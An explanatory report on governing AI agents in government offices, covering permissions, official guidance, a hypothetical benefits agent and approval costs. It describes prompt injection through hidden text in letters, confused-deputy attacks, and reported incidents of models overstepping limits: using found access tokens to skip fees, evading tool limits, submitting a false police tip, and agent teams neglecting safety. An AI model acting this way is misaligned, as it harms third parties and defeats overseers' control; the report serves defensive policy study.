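# Deploying AI agents in government: permissions, authorised knowledge sources and secure integration

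## What an AI agent is and which rules governments have set for it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools. In a government office, the tools are mostly systems the office already runs, such as its case files, mailboxes and payment software. Nearly all governments in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, have adopted some kind of AI, and until recently most of it answered questions or helped officials make decisions. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift towards systems that act. The group's members, who come from several governments and write in their own name, think that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

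A government office that deploys an agent has to do work that a chatbot hardly requires. The office must decide which actions the agent may take and which documents it may rely on, and must connect the agent to networks that hold personal or classified data.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI systems into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. It puts two systems in different classes only where the technical difference affects a public value, such as a citizen's chance to challenge a decision or an auditor's ability to see how the system reached it. A benefits calculator that applies written rules is hand-coded. An auditor can in principle trace each result to a rule, although a person may still be unable to follow thousands of intersecting rules. An agent working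 on the same claim belongs to another class because its steps are not written down beforehand.

### The parts of an agent, followed through one case

A hypothetical benefits office uses an agent to handle 400 cases a day. The agent makes about 15 tool calls (individual requests to other systems) per case, or about 6,000 a day. It has six tools, which let it read a claim file, search the policy manual, query a tax record, draft a letter, propose a case status and send the letter. In one case, a claimant has moved from full-time to part-time work and asks whether her housing support will go up.

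An AI agent consists of a language model and a second program that runs the model in a loop. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file or send anything on its own. The program first gives the model the office's instructions, a description of each tool and the case number. The model then outputs either a final answer or a tool call in a fixed format. If it outputs a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the country's government on digital standards, describes the same loop as a cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting.

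The office writes the instructions once for all cases. Here they state the goal (prepare a reply and a proposed status) and some limits, including that the agent must wait for a caseworker before it sends a letter.

In the claimant's case, the agent makes three calls to fetch her application, her latest payslip and earlier letters from the claim file. It then searches the policy manual four times for the rules on part-time earnings, the date from which a change counts, evidence and backdating. Three queries to the tax record return three months of earnings. The last month's earnings do not match the payslip, so the agent reads the payslip again and finds that it covers five weeks instead of four. Two calls produce a draft letter and a corrected version, and another proposes a new case status. A caseworker checks the sum and accepts, and the fifteenth call sends the letter.

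The model checked the payslip a second time because of what the previous call had returned. No programmer had written that step into the process. Choosing steps this way makes an agent useful, but it also means nobody can list its steps in advance.

A chatbot given the same question would only produce text. It might explain how part-time earnings usually affect housing support and suggest that the claimant send in her payslips. If a caseworker pasted in the file, it might draft a decent letter, but the caseworker would still have to look up the tax record, spot the five-week payslip, change the status and post the reply. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* makes the same distinction between generative AI, which can set out a course of action, and agentic AI, which can try to carry it out.

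The difference between the two is gradual, and the Canadian guide illustrates it with four levels of scheduling a meeting. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts the invitation for approval. At the third, it books the meeting under delegated permissions and notifies the user. At the fourth, it watches for changes and reschedules within set limits. The benefits agent is mostly at the second level, but it would move to the third if its letters went out without a caseworker's check, even if the model stayed the same.

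Retrieval finds passages from the policy manual in a document store and places them in the model's input. The model can then work from the current rule on backdating instead of relying only on what it learned in training.

The other part is memory. Most generative models handle each prompt afresh, so any memory is something that the developers add. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* statements distinguish three sorts:

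- State covers a single task, for example which calls the agent has made and what came back, and disappears when the task ends.
- Short-term memory lasts for a session. Keeping the full exchange costs storage and processing, keeping only the latest messages risks losing context, and summaries are only as good as the summarising.
- Long-term memory sits in a database and carries over from one session to the next.

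The information an agent stores is particularly sensitive in a benefits office, because details of one claimant could appear in another's case. The Australian agency advises departments to define what an agent may store, for how long, and how to delete it.

Each tool call also reaches a system with its own access rules. Before the tax database returns the claimant's earnings, it has to verify who is making the request (authentication) and check what they are allowed to do (authorisation). The agent usually presents an access token, a digital credential that specifies what its holder may access and until when. Least privilege is the principle of giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Under this principle, the benefits agent should be able to read the earnings of the person whose case is open, but not change them or read anyone else's.

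Prompt injection is text in the agent's input that it wrongly treats as instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, an email or a web page. This can happen because the loop described above puts the office's instructions, the manual and the claimant's letter in the same input, so a sentence in the letter telling the agent to mark the claim as approved may work as a command. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

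### The official documents and their legal force

That last document has the widest backing of any discussed here. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five partners: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) gives its publication date as 1 May 2026. The six agencies address government, critical infrastructure and industry. They recommend never granting an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The advice has no legal force, but the NSA encourages organisations, including those in the defence sector, to review it and adopt its measures.

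Australia's civilian rules are more formal. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published its agentic AI addendum on 4 June 2026, extending an existing AI technical standard for federal bodies. The agency lists eight new statements with 25 criteria in total, covering areas such as governance, memory, data, testing and monitoring. Some criteria begin "Agencies must", while others, such as those on memory, begin "Agencies should". A department must make a named human accountable for each agent's decisions, maintain human oversight, and be able to explain how the system reaches its decisions. A project must not move beyond early design or experiment until the department has confirmed that data quality, governance and security are fit for the agent's level of autonomy.

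The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* is labelled "best practice guidance", but the agency expects departments that explore, develop or use agents to apply it. This makes it unclear how binding each "must" in the addendum is. The parent standard has 148 criteria. According to the law firm Dundas Lawyers, the required ones rest on existing legislation, regulation and policy, while the recommended ones are good practice. If the addendum works the same way, each "must" gets its force from an existing law or policy, and a department's lawyers would need to identify the source for each criterion.

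The text is also not entirely consistent on oversight. Its background chapter lists three modes, in which a person approves sensitive actions beforehand, supervises the system live and can pause it, or audits samples afterwards. The mandatory criterion on oversight allows only prior approval or live supervision. An Australian department that relied on later audits alone would therefore fail the criterion, even though the background chapter lists that method.

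Canada's guide comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management policy for federal departments. It is undated but cites an OECD paper from February 2026. It adds two principles, bounded autonomy and recoverability, to the government's earlier ones for generative AI. Bounded autonomy means that explicit limits on data, tools, permissions and scope constrain the agent before anything goes wrong. Users should see a label such as "draft only" and a short, plain-language list of what the agent can and cannot do. Recoverability means that staff can pause or stop the agent and return it to a safe state, with a full log of its actions kept in a system the agent cannot change. The Secretariat wants departments to assume in their designs that agents, tools or credentials may eventually be compromised.

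Under the guide, departments should consider an agent only when they have defined the intended outcomes, made the limits of its decisions explicit, designated who is accountable, and can test, monitor and manage the risks throughout the system's life. The guide offers practical direction and creates no new law, but it directs departments to check in every case whether the older federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies, and to look for further duties in privacy, human rights and language law.

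The Canadian and Australian texts do not fit easily with the six-agency advice, although security agencies of both countries helped to write it. Claim files and tax records are ordinarily considered sensitive, so the invented benefits agent would seem to fall outside the "non-sensitive tasks" in that advice. Yet the Canadian guide's list of opportunities includes reviewing incoming applications, checking them for completeness and retrieving files from approved internal systems, with humans deciding. The Digital Transformation Agency describes collating information so that staff can approve applications efficiently, and mentions payments and entitlements as actions that need prior approval. The security agencies would limit the kind of task, while the digital and management bodies accept more sensitive tasks if a person decides or approves the consequential step. A department that wants to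 follow both sets of advice has to settle this difference for itself, and it is safer to start with the cautious reading.

In the United States, the rules that bind federal agencies mostly concern AI in general. In April 2025, the White House (2025) announced two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies manage themselves. One covers using AI and the other covers buying it. In December, OMB issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their procurement policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with those principles and users can report outputs that violate them. This memorandum expires two years after issue unless OMB's director provides otherwise. It would apply to an agent through the language model the agency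 buys, whatever tools the agency then attaches.

Older laws also apply to agents. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026) explains how agencies should apply the legal definition of a federal record to inputs, outputs and audit trails. If the invented office were a US federal one, some of its log of 6,000 daily tool calls might be a record that the law requires it to keep, so it could not treat the log as disposable.

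The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more specific controls. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for information systems, and an overlay adapts that catalogue to one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project plans five overlays, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. NIST also has a separate project on agent identity. The overlay project's title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026. US federal pages have since used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI, and NIST renamed the project in October but did not change the titles of earlier documents. The change is one of vocabulary, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stand for now. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence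 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies still used the old term.

British public bodies work from guidance, including the UK Government's *AI Insights* series, a technical companion to its general AI Playbook. The series gained four papers on agents in April 2025. The newest advice comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, which on 20 August 2026 urged organisations to isolate agents from other systems, maintain human oversight and control access tightly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this advice followed several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned or unintended actions. The centre calls the advice interim and is developing formal guidance to replace it.

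The European Union's AI Act instead sorts systems into tiers by use and risk. Rystrøm and colleagues object that one tier in this type of classification can hold systems as different as a predictive policing model and a hospital triage assistant, which differ in how explainable they are and who is accountable for them.

Definitions of agentic AI also differ, which causes a smaller difficulty of the same kind. The six security agencies define it as one or more agents. The OECD generally reserves the term for several coordinated agents. The Canadian guide says "one or multiple" in the main text and "multiple" in the glossary. Under the narrower definition, the benefits agent would not count as agentic AI because it works alone. It can still send 400 letters a day, so an office would do better to ask what its system can do than whether it counts as agentic AI.

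## Why a connected agent carries more risk than a chatbot

Suppose the model in the benefits case treats the claimant's five-week payslip as four weeks' pay. It then overstates her weekly earnings by a quarter and concludes that her housing support should fall.

When a chatbot makes the mistake, the wrong sum appears on a caseworker's screen, and she still has to act on it herself. She may notice the dates on the payslip, or she may miss them and copy the wrong sum. But if the office lets an agent send letters and change statuses without a check, the claimant learns that her support is falling before anyone has looked at the payslip. If either system got one case in a hundred wrong, an invented rate, the office's 400 daily cases would produce four errors a day. The agent would send those errors out as letters, while the chatbot's would remain drafts until a person used them.

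An attack can also do more harm through an agent. Suppose a claimant's letter contains a hidden instruction, in white type, to include a neighbour's earnings in the reply. A chatbot that has only the pasted letter may write a confused summary, but it cannot look up the earnings. An agent that can query tax records may retrieve them and send them to the claimant if its account can read anyone's earnings.

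Because an agent has wider reach, it also gives attackers more entry points than a chatbot without tools, which has few. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies count every tool, outside data source and memory store as an additional entry point. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 software frameworks that could let an attacker run their own code.

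Changes to records are also harder to reverse than answers. A caseworker can correct a wrong answer, but if an agent sets the wrong status on a case, other staff and systems may rely on it before anyone notices. The office can restore the old status later, but it cannot take back a letter already sent because of the error.

The agent also brings together data that the office otherwise keeps apart. To handle one case, it reads a claim file, three months of tax data and earlier letters in the same input, and its logs may keep all of it. The six agencies warn that an agent is an attractive target because it pools data this way and holds access keys. Someone who breaks into the agent's logs may learn where people live and why they need help, as well as the earnings they could find in the tax database.

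### Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

An agent acts with the access rights of the person who started it or of a service account, which an organisation sets up for a program instead of a person. A service account that has to cover every request tends to have more access than any single request needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

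The agencies use a hypothetical scenario to show where this can lead. An organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.

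An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow. Nobody had considered the tool dangerous, because it could do little by itself. But it gives the attacker access to the agent's privileges, and the attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs show a trusted agent doing procurement work, so the attack takes longer to detect.

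The agencies call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone without the necessary authority tricks into using its own authority. In the scenario, the payment system's check succeeds because the request comes from an account that may approve payments. The check identifies the program making the request, but not who prompted it. Better protection of the agent's credentials would not have prevented this attack, because the request came from the real agent rather than a thief posing as it.

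The white-type letter works the same way. The claimant has no right to see a neighbour's earnings, but the agent's account does, and the letter is an attempt to use that access. A chatbot with the same compromised minor tool might give a procurement officer false information about a contract, but the officer would still have to log in and approve the payment under her own name.

If the log records every action under the agent's name, an investigator can later see that the agent approved a payment, but not whether an employee, a vendor's email or a compromised tool led it to do so.

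### Errors in chains and teams of agents

Some organisations divide work among several agents. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a small coordination flaw causes planning, retrieval and execution agents to pass unclear subtasks back and forth until the traffic strains the system. Some steps fail, one agent fills the gap with invented output, and the next uses it as fact. If a wrong payment passes through such a chain, it is hard to tell which agent or design choice caused it, because each agent handled only part of the task.

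Those scenarios are illustrations, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. The experiments used five Claude models from Anthropic, which employs two of the paper's four authors. In the software tasks, a manager agent split the work into eight parts for eight coding agents, which could not message one another. No agent was hostile, and all worked towards the same goals.

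One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

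Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An office therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from a team's good result on a different task.

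Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and when they found that it missed patients, they tried to fix it less often. Across the five models, the single agent scored about 24 points higher than the team. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence was weaker in the recommender task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

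Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, a similar combination worked best with Opus 4.1, which had shown a clear gap between the team and the single agent.

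These results come from one family of models and from tasks with deliberately conflicting goals, so they do not predict how often a benefits office would go wrong. But they complicate the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to use separate agents for different functions, with strict boundaries between them, to limit the damage a compromised agent can do. If the benefits office split its agent into a reader, a calculator and a letter-writer, each could do its own part correctly while none compared the letter with the payslip. An office that divides the work this way should also make a person or an agent responsible for the whole case.

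### Attackers, bad instructions and agents that overstep

An agent can take the same harmful action for quite different reasons, and a control that works against one may do nothing about another.

Outside attackers are the most familiar cause of this risk. Dehghantanha distinguishes attackers who talk to the agent directly from those who plant text where the agent will read it, tamper with its software or take over a trusted service. Someone can plant text without ever using the agent, and a benefits office is exposed to this because it has to accept letters and documents from the public. Filtering alone does not reliably stop planted instructions, so the office can also vet its tools, treat incoming text as untrusted and limit what the agent can reach.

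A bad instruction can also come from inside the organisation. In the six agencies' example, an agent that installs security patches has broad rights to change files. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. A careless manager could do similar damage by telling the benefits agent to "clear" all incomplete claims by Friday, if the agent took that to mean closing them. A filter for suspicious documents would not catch either request. The office needs to check whether the person asking may order that action, and to withhold rights the task does not need, such as permission to delete logs from an agent that installs patches.

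Even without an attacker, an agent following an ordinary instruction may overstep by working around an obstacle. The agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to keep a system running and disables security updates to avoid restarts. A developer has since reported real cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted in ways nobody intended on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local government agencies. The cases arose in the company's own tests and internal work, and none was a government deployment. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool.

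In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene, although the site had given no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police in October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable" and confirmed that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

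The police tip was partly a failure of instruction, since a rule against submitting forms would have covered it. Other cases are better examples of overstepping. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file behind a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server directly. During a researcher's statistics project, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. A chatbot could only have told the researcher about the fee.

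The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and, as Bot Mutiny reports, switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also acknowledged that alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, is not yet enough by itself. An office should therefore place its limits on the agent outside the model.

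The rate of such incidents is hard to estimate from these cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the exercise's scope and affected real people and organisations. But the testers had disabled the usual cyber safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found only four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems and no others as severe. Many of those transcripts came from settings where a model had little chance to reach the internet. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the risk in a benefits office, although both suggest that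 risk depends heavily on an agent's access and task.

Many agents can also overstep at once. In StateTech's *When AI Agents Go Too Far* (2026), the public administration scholar Alan Shark describes an OpenAI cybersecurity experiment in which more than 1,000 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. About 700 became involved in unauthorised activity against another AI company, Hugging Face. Shark concludes that government leaders, who have long worried mainly about what AI might say, should now ask what it can do when they permit it to act.

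### What is different about government

Many companies face the risks described so far, but public bodies face them under harder conditions because they exercise legal power over people. If a benefits office's agent wrongly lowers a claimant's housing support, she cannot take her claim to a competing office, and she may miss her rent while she appeals.

People also cannot easily refuse to hand over their data. The law requires them to report earnings to the tax authority, and a claimant who withholds her payslips may lose her benefits. An office that connects these records to an agent exposes people to a risk they had little chance to decline.

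Many of the systems an agent connects to are old, and some can only grant access to all records or none, so the agent may get more access than its task needs. Public services also often run partly on paper and across disconnected systems (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025, *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*), so an overseer who watches only the agent's software may miss part of what happens to a case.

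Public bodies must also keep records and, for many decisions, give reasons that a claimant can challenge. An agent makes this harder because it can take different steps on two occasions even when its instructions look identical. The public body therefore needs to show what the agent did in each claimant's case. A description of how the system usually works is not enough, and neither is the model's own explanation, which may not match what led to the decision.

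The way public bodies approve technology adds to the problem. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials from six agencies: three federal, two state and one municipal. The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which review a project when something changes, such as the type of data or the stage of deployment. Some of these units can veto a project, but oversight generally stops once they approve it. Relations with the units were often adversarial, and some officials said they cut back projects before submitting them for review.

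This arrangement suits software that does the same thing every day better than it suits an agent, whose steps depend on what it reads. It also works poorly when the benefits agent queries a tax record that another department owns, because each department's reviewers may see only part of the process. Six people recruited through a course that one author coordinated cannot represent German government, let alone other governments. Still, their accounts suggest a practical weakness that any department can check for in its own approval process.

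### Whether these are ordinary IT risks

A sceptical security officer might reply that none of these risks is new. Organisations have long given service accounts too much access, and the confused deputy problem is decades older than language models. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners partly agree, describing AI systems as fundamentally IT systems that organisations should manage within existing cyber security frameworks, using familiar principles such as layered defences and tight access control.

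The procurement scenario and the property map both support this view. In the procurement scenario, a conventional payment script with the same broad access and the same single permission review would also have been dangerous in an attacker's hands. The property map's working tokens were in a settings file that a curious person could have read.

Dehghantanha argues instead that agents present a "qualitatively different" attack surface, because they blur the boundaries between the model, its data and the systems where its actions run. A reviewer can tell from a payment script which payments it will make, but an agent's code reveals far less, because the model chooses its steps as it goes, partly from text that strangers wrote. The survey therefore treats the model as an untrusted source of commands that other software must check before they run. The six agencies acknowledge some of this too,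 warning that agents may behave differently under evaluation and that rules designed for human staff do not always work for agents.

The sceptic is mostly right about how to limit the damage but less right about what causes it. Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, just as they limit a hijacked script. But conventional security is mainly designed to detect intruders, stolen credentials and faulty code, and the sepsis teams had none of these. Their agents had legitimate access and sensible instructions, and still left patients untreated because each kept to its own part of the job. Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents intensify problems public bodies already have, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. The existing security team should therefore be in charge of the benefits agent, but should not assume that its checks for the old payment software will be enough.

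## Choosing the tasks an agent may do and the steps a person must approve

An office can avoid many of these risks by giving the agent less to do, so it should choose the tasks before designing technical controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider whether they could shrink or drop a repetitive process, since that may be less risky than handing it to an agent.

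Suppose the invented benefits office used to handle 600 cases a day. In 120, claimants were only confirming that their earnings had not changed. The office could already see this in the tax record, so it stopped asking. Another 80 were changes of address, which a web form now handles the same way every time. The remaining 400 are harder for ordinary software because the letters and payslips have no fixed format and someone has to compare them with the rules.

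Ordinary software can still do part of the work in those cases. Once the agent has found the pay on a payslip and the number of weeks it covers, a simple calculator can work out the weekly figure, and an auditor can check the formula. The Government of Canada, in its guide on agents, tells departments to ask whether an agent is the best way to address the problem and whether the government already has a similar one. It expects agents to be most valuable on tasks that are repeatable, time-consuming and verifiable. A caseworker can verify weekly earnings against a payslip in a minute or two, but cannot quickly check whether a claimant is telling the truth about who lives in the claimant's home. The office therefore leaves disputes of that kind to its staff.

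The office can then use Canada's four conditions for considering an agent to filter tasks. First, it needs a clearly defined outcome, such as "a correct reply and a correct proposed status within five working days"; "better service" is too vague to test. Second, it needs explicit limits on decisions, for example that the agent may propose a status but never set one. Third, one named manager must be accountable, with a delegate for absences, and the office should pause the agent if that manager leaves without handing it over. Fourth, the office must be able to test, monitor and manage the risks. It could start by running the agent on closed cases whose correct results it knows. A task that fails any of these conditions should stay with staff or ordinary software.

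### Setting the level of autonomy

Canada's meeting example has four levels, from suggesting times to rescheduling automatically: assistive, semi-autonomous, high autonomy and adaptive autonomy. In the benefits office, an assistive tool would show the caseworker the relevant rule, and a semi-autonomous one would draft the reply. With high autonomy, the agent would send the letter and notify the caseworker afterwards. With adaptive autonomy, it would monitor the tax records and reopen a claim whenever someone's earnings changed, so people's support could come under review without any request from them. An office should treat the choice to allow this as a policy decision, even if the software offers it as a setting.

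However, one level of freedom for the whole agent is too coarse. The benefits agent already reads claim files without a person's approval, but it needs that approval before it sends a letter. The office needs to decide how much freedom the agent should have for each action.

### Grading the agent's actions

The six security agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. An agent that misreads a payslip may also misjudge whether its own calculation needs checking.

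The Canadian guide has a simpler rule for borderline cases. Agents should be read-only by default, and a person should confirm any action that changes a system's state, such as sending, publishing, spending or updating a record. The exception is when the action's expected impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse it.

The table applies both sets of advice to the benefits agent's six tools. The ratings are invented, and a real office would need to revise the likelihoods after testing.

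| Tool | Impact of an error | Likelihood of error | Can the office undo it? | Grade | Forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claim file | Low within the open case | Low | Not needed within the open case | Run freely | Opening another claimant's file |
| Search the policy manual | Low until someone relies on the result | Medium | Yes, by searching again | Run freely | Searching unapproved sources |
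| Query a tax record | Medium | Low | No, once the data is out | Run with later review | Querying anyone except the claimant |
| Draft a letter | Low until the letter goes out | Medium | Yes | Run freely | Adding another person's data |
| Propose a case status | High if it lowers support | Medium | Partly, through back payments | Wait for approval before it takes effect | Making a status final |
| Send the letter | High | Medium | No | Wait for approval | Writing to an address not on file |

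An office should not connect a tool that the agent must never use, so none of the six tools is forbidden outright. The office instead forbids particular uses of them, and software outside the model has to enforce those limits.

The tax query is the hardest to grade. It changes nothing in the tax database, so the read-only rule would allow it, but the office cannot undo a disclosure. Asking a caseworker to approve three queries in each of 400 cases would add 1,200 approvals a day, nearly all of them routine. A fixed limit restricting each query to the claimant whose case is open removes most of the danger with much less work for caseworkers. The office can review a sample of the queries later.

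An action's grade also has to cover what other systems do in response. The Canadian guide gives the example of a service agent meant only to draft replies and route cases. The office's ticketing system automatically marks a case as closed after some of those actions. During a surge in demand, the agent starts closing cases, and some clients receive incomplete service. The benefits office could make the same mistake if its case software suspended payments as soon as anyone proposed a lower status. The name "propose" would then be misleading, so the office should test what each tool triggers before grading it.

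### When rules on automated decisions apply

An office may also have a legal duty to involve a person. In Canada, that duty comes mainly from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. These are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive can apply even when an official makes the final decision. It applies when a system recommends approving or denying a benefit, or only summarises a client's information for the officer who decides on eligibility. The directive would therefore cover the benefits agent, and it would also cover a pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. It would not cover a calculator that applies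 a published formula or a clerical check that all mandatory fields are complete. About 97 federal institutions are subject to the directive, but the Canada Revenue Agency is not, so a federal benefits office could have duties that the tax agency supplying its data does not.

A department covered by the directive must complete an impact assessment before it puts the system into production. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The resulting percentage puts the system at Level I (up to 25%), Level II (up to 50%), Level III (up to 75%) or Level IV (up to 100%). A department that earns at least 80% of the points for risk reduction may deduct 15% from its risk score.

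Suppose the benefits office scores 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts the agent at Level III. If the office earns at least 62 of the 77 points for risk reduction, its score falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the agent moves down to Level II.

The difference matters because the directive's 2023 text allows decisions at Levels I and II without direct human involvement but requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The current assessment tool still ties the extent of human involvement to the level, but a department should check the exact duties in the amended text. Even if the law allowed the benefits office to drop the human decision at Level II, the office would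 have reason to keep the caseworker's check, because a claimant whose support was wrongly cut could lose her home.

The Australian Government's agentic AI addendum is a technical standard that covers agents whether or not they affect anyone's rights. Besides the accountability and oversight described above, it suggests measures such as ways for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. An agent that reorders office stationery would probably fall outside Canada's directive but within the Australian standard. Under both, a person can intervene in the benefits agent's work, but neither can ensure that this person notices a mistake.

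### The cost of approvals and how often they fail

Under the grades in the table, a caseworker must approve two of the 15 tool calls in each case, one for the status and one for the letter. If each approval takes 90 seconds, an illustrative figure, 400 cases a day would require 20 staff hours, or nearly three caseworkers each spending seven hours a day on approvals. Approving all 15 calls would take 150 hours a day.

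Many offices lack the staff time to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews what the system does before it takes effect. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October that this was "untenable" because the department had lost staff and contract support. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework, an analysis of the networks and a buffer zone separating them from outside traffic. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

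Even an office with enough reviewers may get little protection from them. In *Back to the Future*, two NIST identity specialists warn of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests begin to click "allow" without thinking. They compare it to a known attack in which a thief with a stolen password sends the owner repeated login prompts until the owner approves one. An agent that constantly asks for permission can lead its users to approve requests without thinking, even when there is no attacker.

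The largest measurement of this problem comes from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to manual approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone proves little. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

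A benefits caseworker who spends 90 seconds on each approval would reach her fiftieth after 75 minutes. She would be judging letters instead of computer commands, and she might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. But the testers' decline over a session is a good reason to limit how long anyone reviews without a break.

People outside the software industry also let many unwanted actions through. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 of them to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these unrequested actions. Around a third let the agent read private messages, and 88% let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm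 a flight. The call was harmless, which suggests that people judge whether an action seems useful more readily than whether anyone authorised it. Participants also reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement tested, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of protection.

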